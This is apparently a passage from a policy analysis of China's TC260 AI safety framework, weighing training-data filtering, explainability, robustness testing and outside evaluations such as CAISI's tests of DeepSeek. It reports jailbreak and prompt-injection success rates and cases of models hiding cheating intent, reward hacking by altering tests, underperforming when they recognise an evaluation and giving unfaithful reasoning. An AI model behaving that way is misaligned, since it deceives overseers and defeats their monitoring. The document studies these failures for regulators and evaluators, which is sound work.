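Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is its earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training (the stages after pre-training).

Moonshot's model became steadily better at breaking into software as the company added post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security material mixed into the general data for mid-training, an intermediate stage, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for completing tasks successfully. Moonshot removed both for the public release and kept the general coding material.

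Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had up to three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the usual protections switched on. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The older K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

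The drop is a little larger than it looks, because the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Both versions solve most of the test, which leaves little room for a gap to show, so the gap might be wider on harder tasks. But with the security material filtered out, K3.1 Pro still gained nearly 48 points over K3, about five-sixths of the 57 points it would have gained otherwise.

One explanation is that hacking consists largely of ordinary programming skill. Writing an exploit means reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it breaks, testing the guess, and debugging the attempt, all of which good programmers do. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports this, finding that K3 trailed the best closed models more in reliability and efficiency over long operations than in basic security knowledge. Training on any long coding task is likely to improve that reliability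 and efficiency, so removing security material from the training data leaves most of the gain in hacking ability.

The other explanation is timing. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security from its original training on web text. O'Brien and colleagues kept the unwanted text out from the beginning. Moonshot's figures can't separate the two explanations. Training two smaller coding models from scratch, one without security text, would help.

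Even so, filtering training data from the start would probably not work as well for hacking as it did for biology. Specialised virology facts appear in a limited number of papers, while bug reports, security patches and warnings about unsafe functions are found throughout ordinary code. Removing all of this material would risk producing a model that writes insecure programs because it was not trained on explanations of what makes them insecure.

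### Retrieval and legitimate users

A user can give a filtered model the missing knowledge by pasting in a document or letting the model search the web. In version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 names retrieval as a way for dangerous weapons knowledge to reach users. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract came with the question, because filtering had not affected their ability to read.

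They argue that giving a model a search tool adds limited danger, because a person with the same tool could find the document without the model. That is fair for a single paper, but less convincing for an agent that goes through hundreds of papers, translates them and explains to a beginner how they fit together, because much of the difficulty lies in that work.

Another technique, circuit breaking, covers part of the gap by training a finished model so that its internal processing of a chosen subject becomes scrambled. Models treated this way mostly failed to answer even when given the abstract, but further training on unrelated text quickly undoes the effect. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best overall protection, but no model withstood an attacker who both trained it further and supplied the documents. For a chatbot that a company runs itself, screening what the search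 tool returns is more practical, but a clause about training data doesn't cover that.

Retrieval can also help defensive research, which needs some of the material that filtering removes. Vaccine developers, for example, have to read about dangerous viruses. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep such material in a separate database and connect its model to it only for trusted users. A laboratory running an open-weight model could supply the material itself.

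Filtering training data works better for withholding facts than for limiting skills. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* gives the company's argument that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same ability as finding one to exploit it. If Moonshot had reduced the model's hacking ability enough to bring the score back to 33%, it would probably also have taken a useful tool away from those defenders.

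### Why the measure matters most for open weights

A company that runs its own model can screen prompts and answers, suspend suspicious accounts and withdraw a bad release. It loses these controls once other people have the weights. The rollback guideline in version 1.0, for instance, doesn't work for copies on other people's machines, and it is hard to trace who has them. Refusal training remains in the weights when they are copied, but anyone with modest skill can remove it.

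An attacker may not have needed to remove Kimi K3's safeguards. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that government testers found the safeguards did not prevent the model from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. Filtering training data is one of the few measures that can still have an effect after a model is downloaded, because the model contains less dangerous knowledge to recover.

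Keeping this knowledge out of training data delays attackers and raises their costs by modest amounts. The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps can run more. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing time. The WMDP data sets and tests, which were designed to be harmless, cost more than $200,000 to build.

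An attacker who finds the released K3.1 Pro too weak can also download a different model, such as DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own test. Filtering by one developer therefore achieves little unless the others filter their training data too. This is a good reason to put the measure in a national framework, although the framework would not cover developers abroad, and a common rule would need an agreed definition of what to remove.

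### How an evaluator could test it

Outsiders can test this measure better than most of the data clauses, because filtering is meant to have a detectable effect on the finished model. The table lists reasonable checks.

| Question | Test | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the filter catch its target? | Add marked documents to a copy of the corpus and count how many get through | The developer's filter |
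| Does the model lack the knowledge? | Ask questions with no documents or search tool | Access to the model |
| Does it stay out? | Train the model further on the subject for a fixed number of steps, then ask again | The weights |
| Does retrieval restore it? | Ask again with relevant passages supplied | Access to the model |
| What did filtering cost? | Compare ordinary science and coding scores with those of an unfiltered twin | A second model |

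The twin, an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, is the hardest item to get. Without it, a low score on weapons questions could mean that filtering worked or only that the model is weak. Only the developer could train a full-size model both ways. Moonshot ran this comparison, and Maier suggests asking other developers to do the same. Where that is too expensive, an evaluator could train two small models on samples of the filtered and unfiltered corpora, much as O'Brien and colleagues did. The developer would have to provide the samples.

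Test design also affects results. Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gives 46%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Hacking tests can mislead by giving partial credit. According to NIST, whose AI centre took part in the evaluation, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which credits each milestone on the way to a working exploit. That is close to its 33.3% on Moonshot's test. But TechInformed reports that on the 41 ExploitBench tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never got as far as running its own code, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. Evaluators who want to see the effect of filtering should pick tasks that the unfiltered model solves about half the time.

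The questions that would best test a model's knowledge of nuclear and chemical weapons would themselves be dangerous, so most evaluators will have to use harmless substitutes, as WMDP-Bio does. Government weapons specialists could write and run secret tests. Developers also have reason to withhold lists of the documents they remove, as O'Brien and colleagues did, because attackers could use the lists to find dangerous material.

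Each of these tests yields a number, but TC260 sets no threshold to compare it with. Moonshot's own rule is to avoid releasing open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is easier to apply than a ban on "sensitive data", but it becomes looser every time a competitor releases a stronger closed model. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, offers an example safety framework that instead requires developers to judge the effect of mitigations, including training data filtering, against the measured risk. It allows release only if the remaining risk is acceptable. For an open-weight model, a developer would have to measure that risk after an attacker's further training, with the documents supplied.

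## Explaining how a model reaches its outputs

The first technical measure in version 1.0 of the framework concerns explainability, the ability to say truthfully why a model produced an output. This is much harder than finding out whether a model lacks weapons knowledge, which an evaluator can do by asking it questions. An output comes from billions of multiplications, and none of the numbers has a label.

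In clause 4.1.1(a), TC260 calls for constant improvement in the explainability and predictability of AI. It wants clear explanations of a system's internal structure, its reasoning, the interfaces that connect it to other software, and its results. These explanations should accurately reflect "the process by which AI systems produce outcomes".

### Documents, reasons and causes

The clause combines three demands of very different difficulty. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans and turns down an applicant. The bank can document the system by recording the type of model, its training data and the customer information it takes as input. The bank can also give the applicant a reason, such as two late payments last year. A causal account would identify what actually caused the decision, which might be the applicant's postcode.

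Any competent bank can write the documents and attach a reason to every refusal. The words "accurately reflecting" make the requirement difficult to meet, because they rule out a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

TC260 seems to have known that methods for explaining models were incomplete. Clause 5.6 of version 1.0 lists explainability again as a research task and calls for work on transparency, trustworthiness and error correction in AI decisions. The pairing table matches this clause to the same risk as the clause that says companies should explain their models accurately.

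By version 3.0, poor explainability has moved from first to fifth on the list of risks, behind hallucination, unreliable safety mechanisms, injection attacks and unexpected model behaviour. The description has barely changed. TC260 still warns that outputs may be hard to predict and that faults may be hard to correct or trace to whoever is responsible. But two of the risks now ahead of it make explanation more important. One is that outsiders struggle to audit the safety mechanisms of closed models. The other is that a model may deceive its evaluators, in which case asking it to explain itself would be a weak check. TC260 cites industry reports of models that recognised a test and then lowered their performance or disguised what they had done.

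### Scoring the inputs

The most common tool for a model like the bank's is feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its share in the result. Many companies use SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It borrows a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. The score of input *i*, out of *n* inputs, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

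Here S is any group of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the model's average output given only the inputs in S. The formula calculates how much adding input *i* changes the output, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added.

For example, a model might estimate an applicant's chance of approval from income and late payments. It gives 60% with neither input, 70% with income alone, 30% with late payments alone, and 35% with both. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its score is the average, +7.5. Late payments subtract 30 points if they come first and 35 if they come second, so their score is −32.5. The two scores add up to −25, the change from 60% to 35%, and the applicant can see from them that late payments lowered the chance of approval.

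The weak point is v(S). The model always needs a value for every input, so to work out its output "without" the income, the program fills in other customers' incomes and averages the results. This produces records of people who could hardly exist, such as a student with a director's salary. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, from 2020, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this. They built classifiers that recognised the artificial records and treated them fairly while discriminating by race on real ones. The resulting explanations could make a racist model look harmless. (LIME is another attribution method that also works by altering inputs.)

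Attribution can also fail when no one is cheating. For image models, a popular form of attribution is a heat map of the pixels that mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained parameters of image models with random numbers and drew the maps again. Some methods produced almost the same map, so it can't have depended much on what the model had learned. An inspector could run this check on any attribution tool a company relies on, and it takes little work.

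张润驰, 岳中刚, 张国法 and colleagues (2026), in *数字金融场景中人工智能模型可解释性风险的特征与治理研究*, trace poor explainability in digital finance partly to complicated algorithms and hidden bias in the data. They also blame a conflict of aims, since developers optimise a model for one goal while regulators want it to be explainable. Model updates are another cause, because they can make an earlier explanation invalid. In principle, developers can easily fix this by redoing the explanation for each release, but someone has to require them to do so.

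Banks can also use simpler models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should use models simple enough to read instead of trying to explain black boxes. On tables of well-chosen facts, such as credit records, simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones. A points-based scorecard would satisfy clause 4.1.1(a) in full, because adding up the points is the whole calculation and needs no separate explanation. This approach doesn't work for chatbots, because nobody knows how to build one from a model that simple.

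### Looking inside a language model

Attribution can mark which words of a prompt influenced a language model's answer, but to learn what the model did with those words, researchers have to examine its internal activity. The model's individual units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the internal activity as a combination of "sparse features", only a few of which, out of millions, are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning. In 2024 Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when researchers strengthened the feature, the model kept mentioning the bridge in its answers.

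In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing, which follows how features affect one another on the way to an answer. The method goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers build a replacement model, in which readable features stand in for part of the original model's machinery.
2. They run one prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature pushed on later features and on the output.
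3. They remove the weak links, group similar features and read the graph that remains.
4. They go back to the original model, suppress or swap the features that seem to matter, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In one example, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas becoming active as an intermediate step before the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. This is a causal account in the clause's sense, at least for that step, because the researchers changed the cause and got the effect they expected.

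The pairing table matches unreliable output to the explainability clause as well as to secure development. Explaining a false answer doesn't make it true, but it can show developers where to look for one source of hallucination. Anthropic's researchers found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that lead the model to decline questions by default, and others, active for familiar names, that switch this refusal off. When they artificially activated the familiar-name features for an unknown person, the model invented facts about that person.

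Anthropic itself reported large limits. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. In tests on a smaller research model, the best replacement model chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. The method also didn't explain how the model determines which earlier words to attend to, which on some prompts accounts for most of its behavior.

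Later work has made the tools more useful, but they are still incomplete. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic found and suppressed internal representations linked to the model recognising that it was being tested. In some cases the model then behaved worse. TC260 raises the concern in version 3.0 that models may behave better when they recognise a test, and asking the model questions would probably not have revealed this. In November 2025, OpenAI trained small models with most of their connections set to zero. The parts that carried out simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark correctly, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality, so people could trace them by hand. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of equal ability, which makes the approach impractical for a commercial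 chatbot.

These methods can help an inspector find out whether a model has a particular hidden tendency, but they mostly can't explain why a chatbot gave one customer a particular long answer. The clause uses the same wording for both cases.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, which looks like the explanation that TC260 wants. This reasoning takes almost no extra effort to obtain, and anyone can read it. Some Chinese developers show it to users in full, as DeepSeek does with R1, an open-weight model from January 2025.

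A model's written reasoning is useful for supervising it. In March 2025 OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks, such as altering the tests instead of fixing the code. A monitor that read the reasoning as well as the actions caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that read only the actions. Models often wrote openly in their reasoning that they were going to cheat.

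A model's written reasoning may not be the real reason for its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A), then asked a new question. The models chose (A) more often, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of hard tasks. When they argued for a wrong answer, they almost never mentioned the pattern.

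In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models trained to reason at length disclose what influences their answers. Researchers asked a question, then asked it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very likely caused the switch, so an honest explanation should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In a separate experiment, researchers trained models in settings where using a loophole earned reward. The models learned to use the loophole on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

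Circuit tracing found the same gap between a model's explanation and its computation in a simple addition problem. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it used two parallel paths, one to estimate the rough size of the sum and the other to find its last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. It had presumably learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

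Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. In the same work on cheating, OpenAI also tried penalising the model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model mostly stopped openly stating that it intended to cheat, but it kept cheating and hid its intention. OpenAI advised developers against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning.

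This matters for clause 4.1.1(a) because a company under pressure to show good explanations might reward its model for tidy, acceptable reasoning, as OpenAI did in an experiment. The resulting text could satisfy readers while hiding more. A vague duty to explain, enforced by people reading the explanations, could leave inspectors worse informed than no duty at all.

### What Chinese regulators check

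Chinese regulators mostly ask for documents. Since March 2022, rules on recommendation algorithms have required a provider whose service can shape public opinion to register its algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication that explains the algorithm's basic principle, how it runs, where the provider uses it and for what purpose. The CAC published its first list, of 30 algorithms, in August 2022. A published entry is typically a few short paragraphs, closer to a product description than to an engineering document.

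The 2023 rules on generative AI require a provider to explain, when inspectors ask, the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. GB/T 42888-2023, a recommended standard in force since March 2024, sets security requirements for machine-learning algorithms and the services that use them, along with a procedure for assessing them. With these, an assessor can establish that a company knows what it has built and manages it carefully, which covers the documentation part of clause 4.1.1(a) fairly well.

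Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law gives people a legal right to demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them, and to refuse a decision made by a machine alone. 刘 (2026), in *2026 网安周｜打破“算法黑箱”，让透明守护公平*, presents this to the public as a right to know the rules behind a score, in cases such as credit checks, job screening and insurance pricing, and a right to have a person review the result. TC260 similarly asked service providers, in clause 6.2(d) of version 1.0, to prepare "explanatory plans" for AI decisions with a significant impact.

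Article 24 includes no test of whether the explanation is true, though. A bank can answer a rejected applicant by citing late payments even when the postcode mattered more, and the applicant has no practical way to find out. Human review helps only if the reviewer can find out which factor mattered more.

Routine checks of causal accounts don't seem to be coming soon either. Wang's list of missing tests, as CCTV News reported it, did not include explainability. Those priorities may be sensible, since a backdoor can do more damage than a poor explanation, but the omission suggests that officials don't expect anyone to measure compliance with this clause soon.

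### Is an aspiration enough?

Leaving the clause vague is defensible. The field moves quickly, and Anthropic's circuit-tracing papers came out only six months after version 1.0. If TC260 had required a specific method in 2024, it would probably have picked something like SHAP, and companies would now be filing attribution reports that they could fake if they tried. A rule requiring companies to explain every output or withdraw the product would ban every large language model, which no government wants. A general clause avoids both mistakes and shows researchers and funders that the state cares about the problem.

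The last of these benefits is limited, because researchers already had a signal and a source of funding. China's main funder of basic science, the National Natural Science Foundation, opened a major research programme on explainable and general AI methods in 2021, three years before the framework.

The objection to clause 4.1.1(a) is that no company can fail to meet it. TC260 sets no baseline or deadline for "constantly improved", so a company could comply by publishing one more paragraph about its model each year. Wen's idea that regulators could use the framework as a yardstick doesn't work for this clause, because it sets no standard to measure against. A research goal can reasonably be this open-ended, and clause 5.6 already states one. But TC260 lists clause 4.1.1(a) as a technical countermeasure to a named risk, so it should include at least one requirement that a careless company would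 fail to meet.

### A version that a company could fail

TC260 could keep the aspiration and add a few duties that current methods can support. The table sketches one possible set.

| Duty | Check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Record the model version, inputs and settings behind each important decision | Pick past decisions at random and rerun them from the records | Every sampled decision can be reproduced |
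| Give true reasons for refusals in credit, hiring and insurance | Change the factors named in the reason and run the case again | The decision changes in at least 95% of 1,000 cases |
| Measure how far written reasoning can be trusted | Plant hints and count how often the reasoning mentions them | A published figure, with no minimum at first |
| Declare any training that rewarded or penalised written reasoning | Inspect the training settings and logs | The declaration matches the logs |

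The check on reasons tests directly whether the stated reason caused the decision. If the bank cites two late payments for a refusal, the assessor deletes them from a copy of the record and runs the model again. If the model still refuses, the reason was false or incomplete. A sample of 1,000 is large enough to distinguish accurate banks from inaccurate ones. With a limit of 50 failures, a bank whose reasons are right 97% of the time would average about 30 failures and almost always pass, while a bank at 93% would average 70 and pass less than once in a hundred tries.

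A bank could game this by always naming something drastic, such as an income three times too low, since tripling their income would get most people a loan. So the assessor should also change things the bank did not name, starting with postcode, sex and age, and see whether the decision changes. These altered records are real except for one fact, so they are much harder for a model to detect than the artificial records that Slack and colleagues exploited. Changing postcode alone can still produce an unusual customer, though, because postcode is correlated with income and other facts.

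The hint test needs many questions because only the cases in which the hint changes the answer count. If hints work one time in ten, 2,000 questions give about 200 usable cases. A measured rate of 25% would then be accurate to within about six points either way, which is enough to tell a model at 25% from one at 40%. The assessor has to invent new hints each time, or developers will train on the old ones. A minimum score would be a mistake for now, since the easiest way to reach it would be to train the model to mention hints, and a passing score would then be little evidence about its reasoning elsewhere.

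Training declarations require the least work of these measures. A penalty meant for a model's actions could accidentally affect its reasoning too, so a company would have to check its training settings before signing, and much of the benefit would come from that check.

Regulators should probably wait to impose duties concerning a model's internal mechanisms, except where a company makes a claim about them. If a developer tells regulators it has found and removed the features behind some bad behaviour, an assessor with the weights can test that claim by suppressing or restoring those features and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Any capable laboratory could do this for an open-weight model without permission, but the developer of a closed model would have to give the assessor access, as it would for a search for hidden objectives or backdoors.

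Credit models are small, so a bank could run the check on reasons in an afternoon. A chatbot developer that updates its model every few weeks has more work, because figures measured on one version may not hold for the next. TC260 could reasonably ask for the full set of figures for each major release and a smaller set after each update.

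## Making models robust and testing what they say

An inspector can judge a chatbot's answer without knowing why the chatbot gave it. Chinese standards set question banks, sample sizes and pass marks for judging answers, which makes this the most testable part of the system. The tests show fairly well how a model treats ordinary users but reveal little about how it responds to attackers. Some leading Chinese models refuse almost every harmful request when it is made plainly, yet comply with nearly all of them under attack.

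### Three clauses and three kinds of failure

In version 1.0, TC260 covers robustness in clause 4.1.1(b), on secure development, and clause 4.2.1(a), on anti-tampering, which is meant to keep a running model's outputs reliable. In clause 4.2.3(a), it calls for technical means to identify unexpected, untruthful or inaccurate outputs, which companies should then handle according to law. This is the document's most direct demand about wrong answers, but TC260 put it under risks to public opinion, so the pairing table doesn't connect it to unreliable output, which is a model risk.

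Different failures need different fixes. A car that misreads a road sign in low sun lacks robustness, though nobody intended the error, and more varied training data would help. If someone words a request so that a model gives instructions it was trained to refuse, they have found a jailbreak, and the defence has to allow for an opponent who will try again. When a chatbot invents a court case in reply to an honest question, the developer needs to train it to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information.

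TC260 named adversarial training in version 2.0, and in version 3.0 it describes the threats in more detail. The entry on injection attacks covers specially crafted inputs and malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. For agents, TC260 warns of tools that return contaminated replies and of attackers who hijack the agent's goal. For robots, it lists glare, blocked views and false signals to the sensors. It also notes that users of open models can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms, and that the developer can't patch every copy.

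### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training began with image classifiers, where a change too small for people to notice could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a formula:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, and L a measure of how wrong the model is. The inner part searches for the change δ, no larger than ε, that raises L the most, and the outer part adjusts θ to lower L on the changed image. In practice, a program alters each training image to mislead the model, then trains the model on the altered image with the correct label.

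Madry and colleagues tested adversarial training on small colour photographs, letting attacks change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. An ordinary network classified 95.2% of the unaltered photographs correctly and 3.5% of the attacked ones. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked photographs to 45.8% but lowered it on unaltered ones to 87.3%. It also took several times as much computation as ordinary training, because the program had to construct an attack at every step.

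The formula is harder to apply to a chatbot because nobody can write down ε. Someone altering a photograph to fool a model has to keep it looking the same, but someone attacking a chatbot can rephrase a request in any language, at any length, over any number of messages. Developers therefore have to collect or generate examples of attacks and train the model to refuse them. The model then resists those attacks and some similar ones, but somebody has to test each new model to find out how well it resists new attacks.

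A developer told only to carry out adversarial training could comply by training on 50 old attacks in an afternoon. A useful requirement would specify which attacks the model must withstand, or at least how much effort testers must spend looking for new ones.

### Classifiers and red-teaming

Classifiers are separate programs, usually smaller models, that check what goes into the main model and what comes out. An input classifier can block a dangerous request before the model answers it. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through, so it can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked harmless. Classifiers are also easier to update than the main model, which helps when a new attack appears months before the next release.

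Anthropic published figures for such a system in early 2025. It tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks on a version of Claude, and the classifiers cut their success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed about 24% more computation. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration for several days, and four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of forbidden questions. One of the four found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that works on nearly any forbidden request.

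If the layers failed independently, refusal training that stops 90% of attacks and two classifiers that stop 80% each would together let through only 0.4%. The true figure is probably higher, because an attacker keeps whatever beats one layer and adapts it to the next.

Red-teaming means having people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. It protects people only after the developer fixes those weaknesses, for example by adding the successful attacks to the training data. It is also the only one of the three techniques that tests how well the other two work.

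*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how much the results of robustness tests depend on the quality of the attacks. The researchers tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, using methods adapted to each one. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. The original tests had used attacks that didn't take the defence into account, but real attackers have every reason to adapt to it.

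### The output tests

GB/T 45654-2025, the general standard for generative AI services, includes a bank of questions on the listed content risks and a minimum rate of acceptable answers. It also sets a minimum refusal rate for questions a model should refuse and a maximum for questions it should answer. This design comes from the standard's 2024 predecessor, TC260-003, and the table shows the 2024 figures.

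| Test | Question bank | Random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | At least 2,000 questions, covering every listed risk | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

Providers build the banks and are supposed to refresh them about once a month. They check the content sample by hand, with keywords, and with a classifier, and each method has a 90% pass mark.

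The best feature of the design is that it pairs two refusal tests, so a model fails if it refuses too many harmless questions or too few of the questions it should refuse. The questions a model must answer include China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes, along with personal matters such as age, occupation and health. A provider therefore can't pass by making its chatbot avoid every political subject, because the chatbot has to give answers on these subjects that an assessor will accept.

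A sample of 1,000 questions also separates good models from bad ones quite sharply. A model that gives unacceptable answers to 8% of the questions in the bank will pass about 99% of the time, while one that does so for 12% will pass about 3% of the time.

Because the pass mark is a single overall percentage, a model can pass while failing every question on some risks. TC260-003 suggests at least 50 questions for each of the 17 most sensitive risks, which include inciting the overthrow of the state and various forms of discrimination. A sample of half the bank would contain about 25 questions on each. A model that failed every question on three of these risks would have only about 75 failures, and the pass mark allows 100. A minimum score for each risk would fix this, but the samples would also have to grow, because 25 questions is a small number to judge by.

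Providers who write their own questions can write easy ones. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that CAC officials also put their own batches of questions to models before approving them, which reduces this problem somewhat. Outsiders don't know either set of questions, so they can't tell how hard the test was.

### Answers that are merely wrong

TC260 admits in version 3.0 that decisions based on statistics can't be absolutely reliable, but the output tests barely cover hallucination. TC260-003 lists inaccuracy as a risk for services with special safety needs, such as medical information and psychological counselling. The main categories don't count a general chatbot's factual errors, such as a wrong treaty date, as failures.

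Factual questions would be easy to add to the bank, but they need careful scoring. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary tests encourage models to make up answers. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model always does better by guessing. They suggest stating a confidence threshold t and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

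An inspector could run this kind of test on any chatbot without the developer's help. It would also make clause 4.2.3(a) more concrete, because a company can currently say that it identifies inaccurate outputs "by technical means" without showing how many it misses.

### Why a question bank misses attackers

A question bank measures a model's average failure rate. The assessor draws questions at random, asks each one as written, and counts the failures. An attacker needs only one wording that works. A model can rarely fail on the bank's questions and still fail badly on an attacker's wording, and a larger sample won't reveal this because that wording isn't in the bank.

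*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Moonshot's model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when its safeguards were attacked. If the Chinese test used similar requests, the model would fail to refuse about one of 300 direct questions, well within the 15 that the pass mark allows. Under the most effective attack, it would fail to refuse nearly all of them.

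These requests differ from those in a Chinese question bank, which concentrate on political content and discrimination, so this is an illustration and not a test result. "Up to" also means that 99.4% is the worst figure FAR.AI obtained, but it is so far from 0.3% that a more typical figure would probably lead to the same conclusion.

Developers can train on questions they have seen, which inflates a model's score if it has memorised the right responses. Refreshing the bank each month prevents this, but the new questions are still plain questions. In CCTV News' report on version 3.0, Li Yangchun described testing whose content, scope and settings change as the technology develops. This would be an improvement if "content" came to include attacks.

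A good argument for keeping the question bank is that most users aren't attackers. Hundreds of millions of people use Chinese chatbots, and a model that gives bad answers to 10% of ordinary sensitive questions does harm every day without anyone jailbreaking it. This argument doesn't apply to weapons or hacking, where a few determined people could do most of the damage.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

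The best-known outside evaluation of Chinese models came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI centre at NIST. In September 2025, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some of them private, to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also built agents on the models and, in a simulated environment, planted malicious instructions in the material the agents worked with. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents based on the American models, and some sent phishing emails or passed on login details. TC260 describes this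 injection threat in version 3.0.

The comparison is open to fair objections. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which presented the results as a reason not to rely on Chinese AI. CAISI also tested the models themselves, while most Chinese users use DeepSeek through an app with its own filters. DeepSeek had made a similar point that month in its *Nature* paper on R1. It rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with an older OpenAI model's, and reported that adding its risk control system made the model much safer.

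That reply applies only to people who use the app. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filters, and CAISI's comparison group included an American open-weight model. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the private organisation FAR.AI, reported in May that low-skill attackers succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, including weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. By these figures, DeepSeek's newer model was no harder to break than R1-0528, though the tests differed.

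CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated what it judged to be inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. GB/T 45654 treats such narratives in the opposite way, so an answer about China's political system could pass the Chinese test and fail CAISI's. For political content, both governments' pass rates therefore partly measure agreement with the assessor. Requests for help with nerve agents don't have this problem, since both governments want the model to refuse.

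### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Results from evaluations inside China are more mixed. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. For each domain, the platform combines a model's dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards into a single risk index.

Its first report, on the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the highest risk index recorded rose over the preceding year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk throughout. Risk for the Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in some domains.

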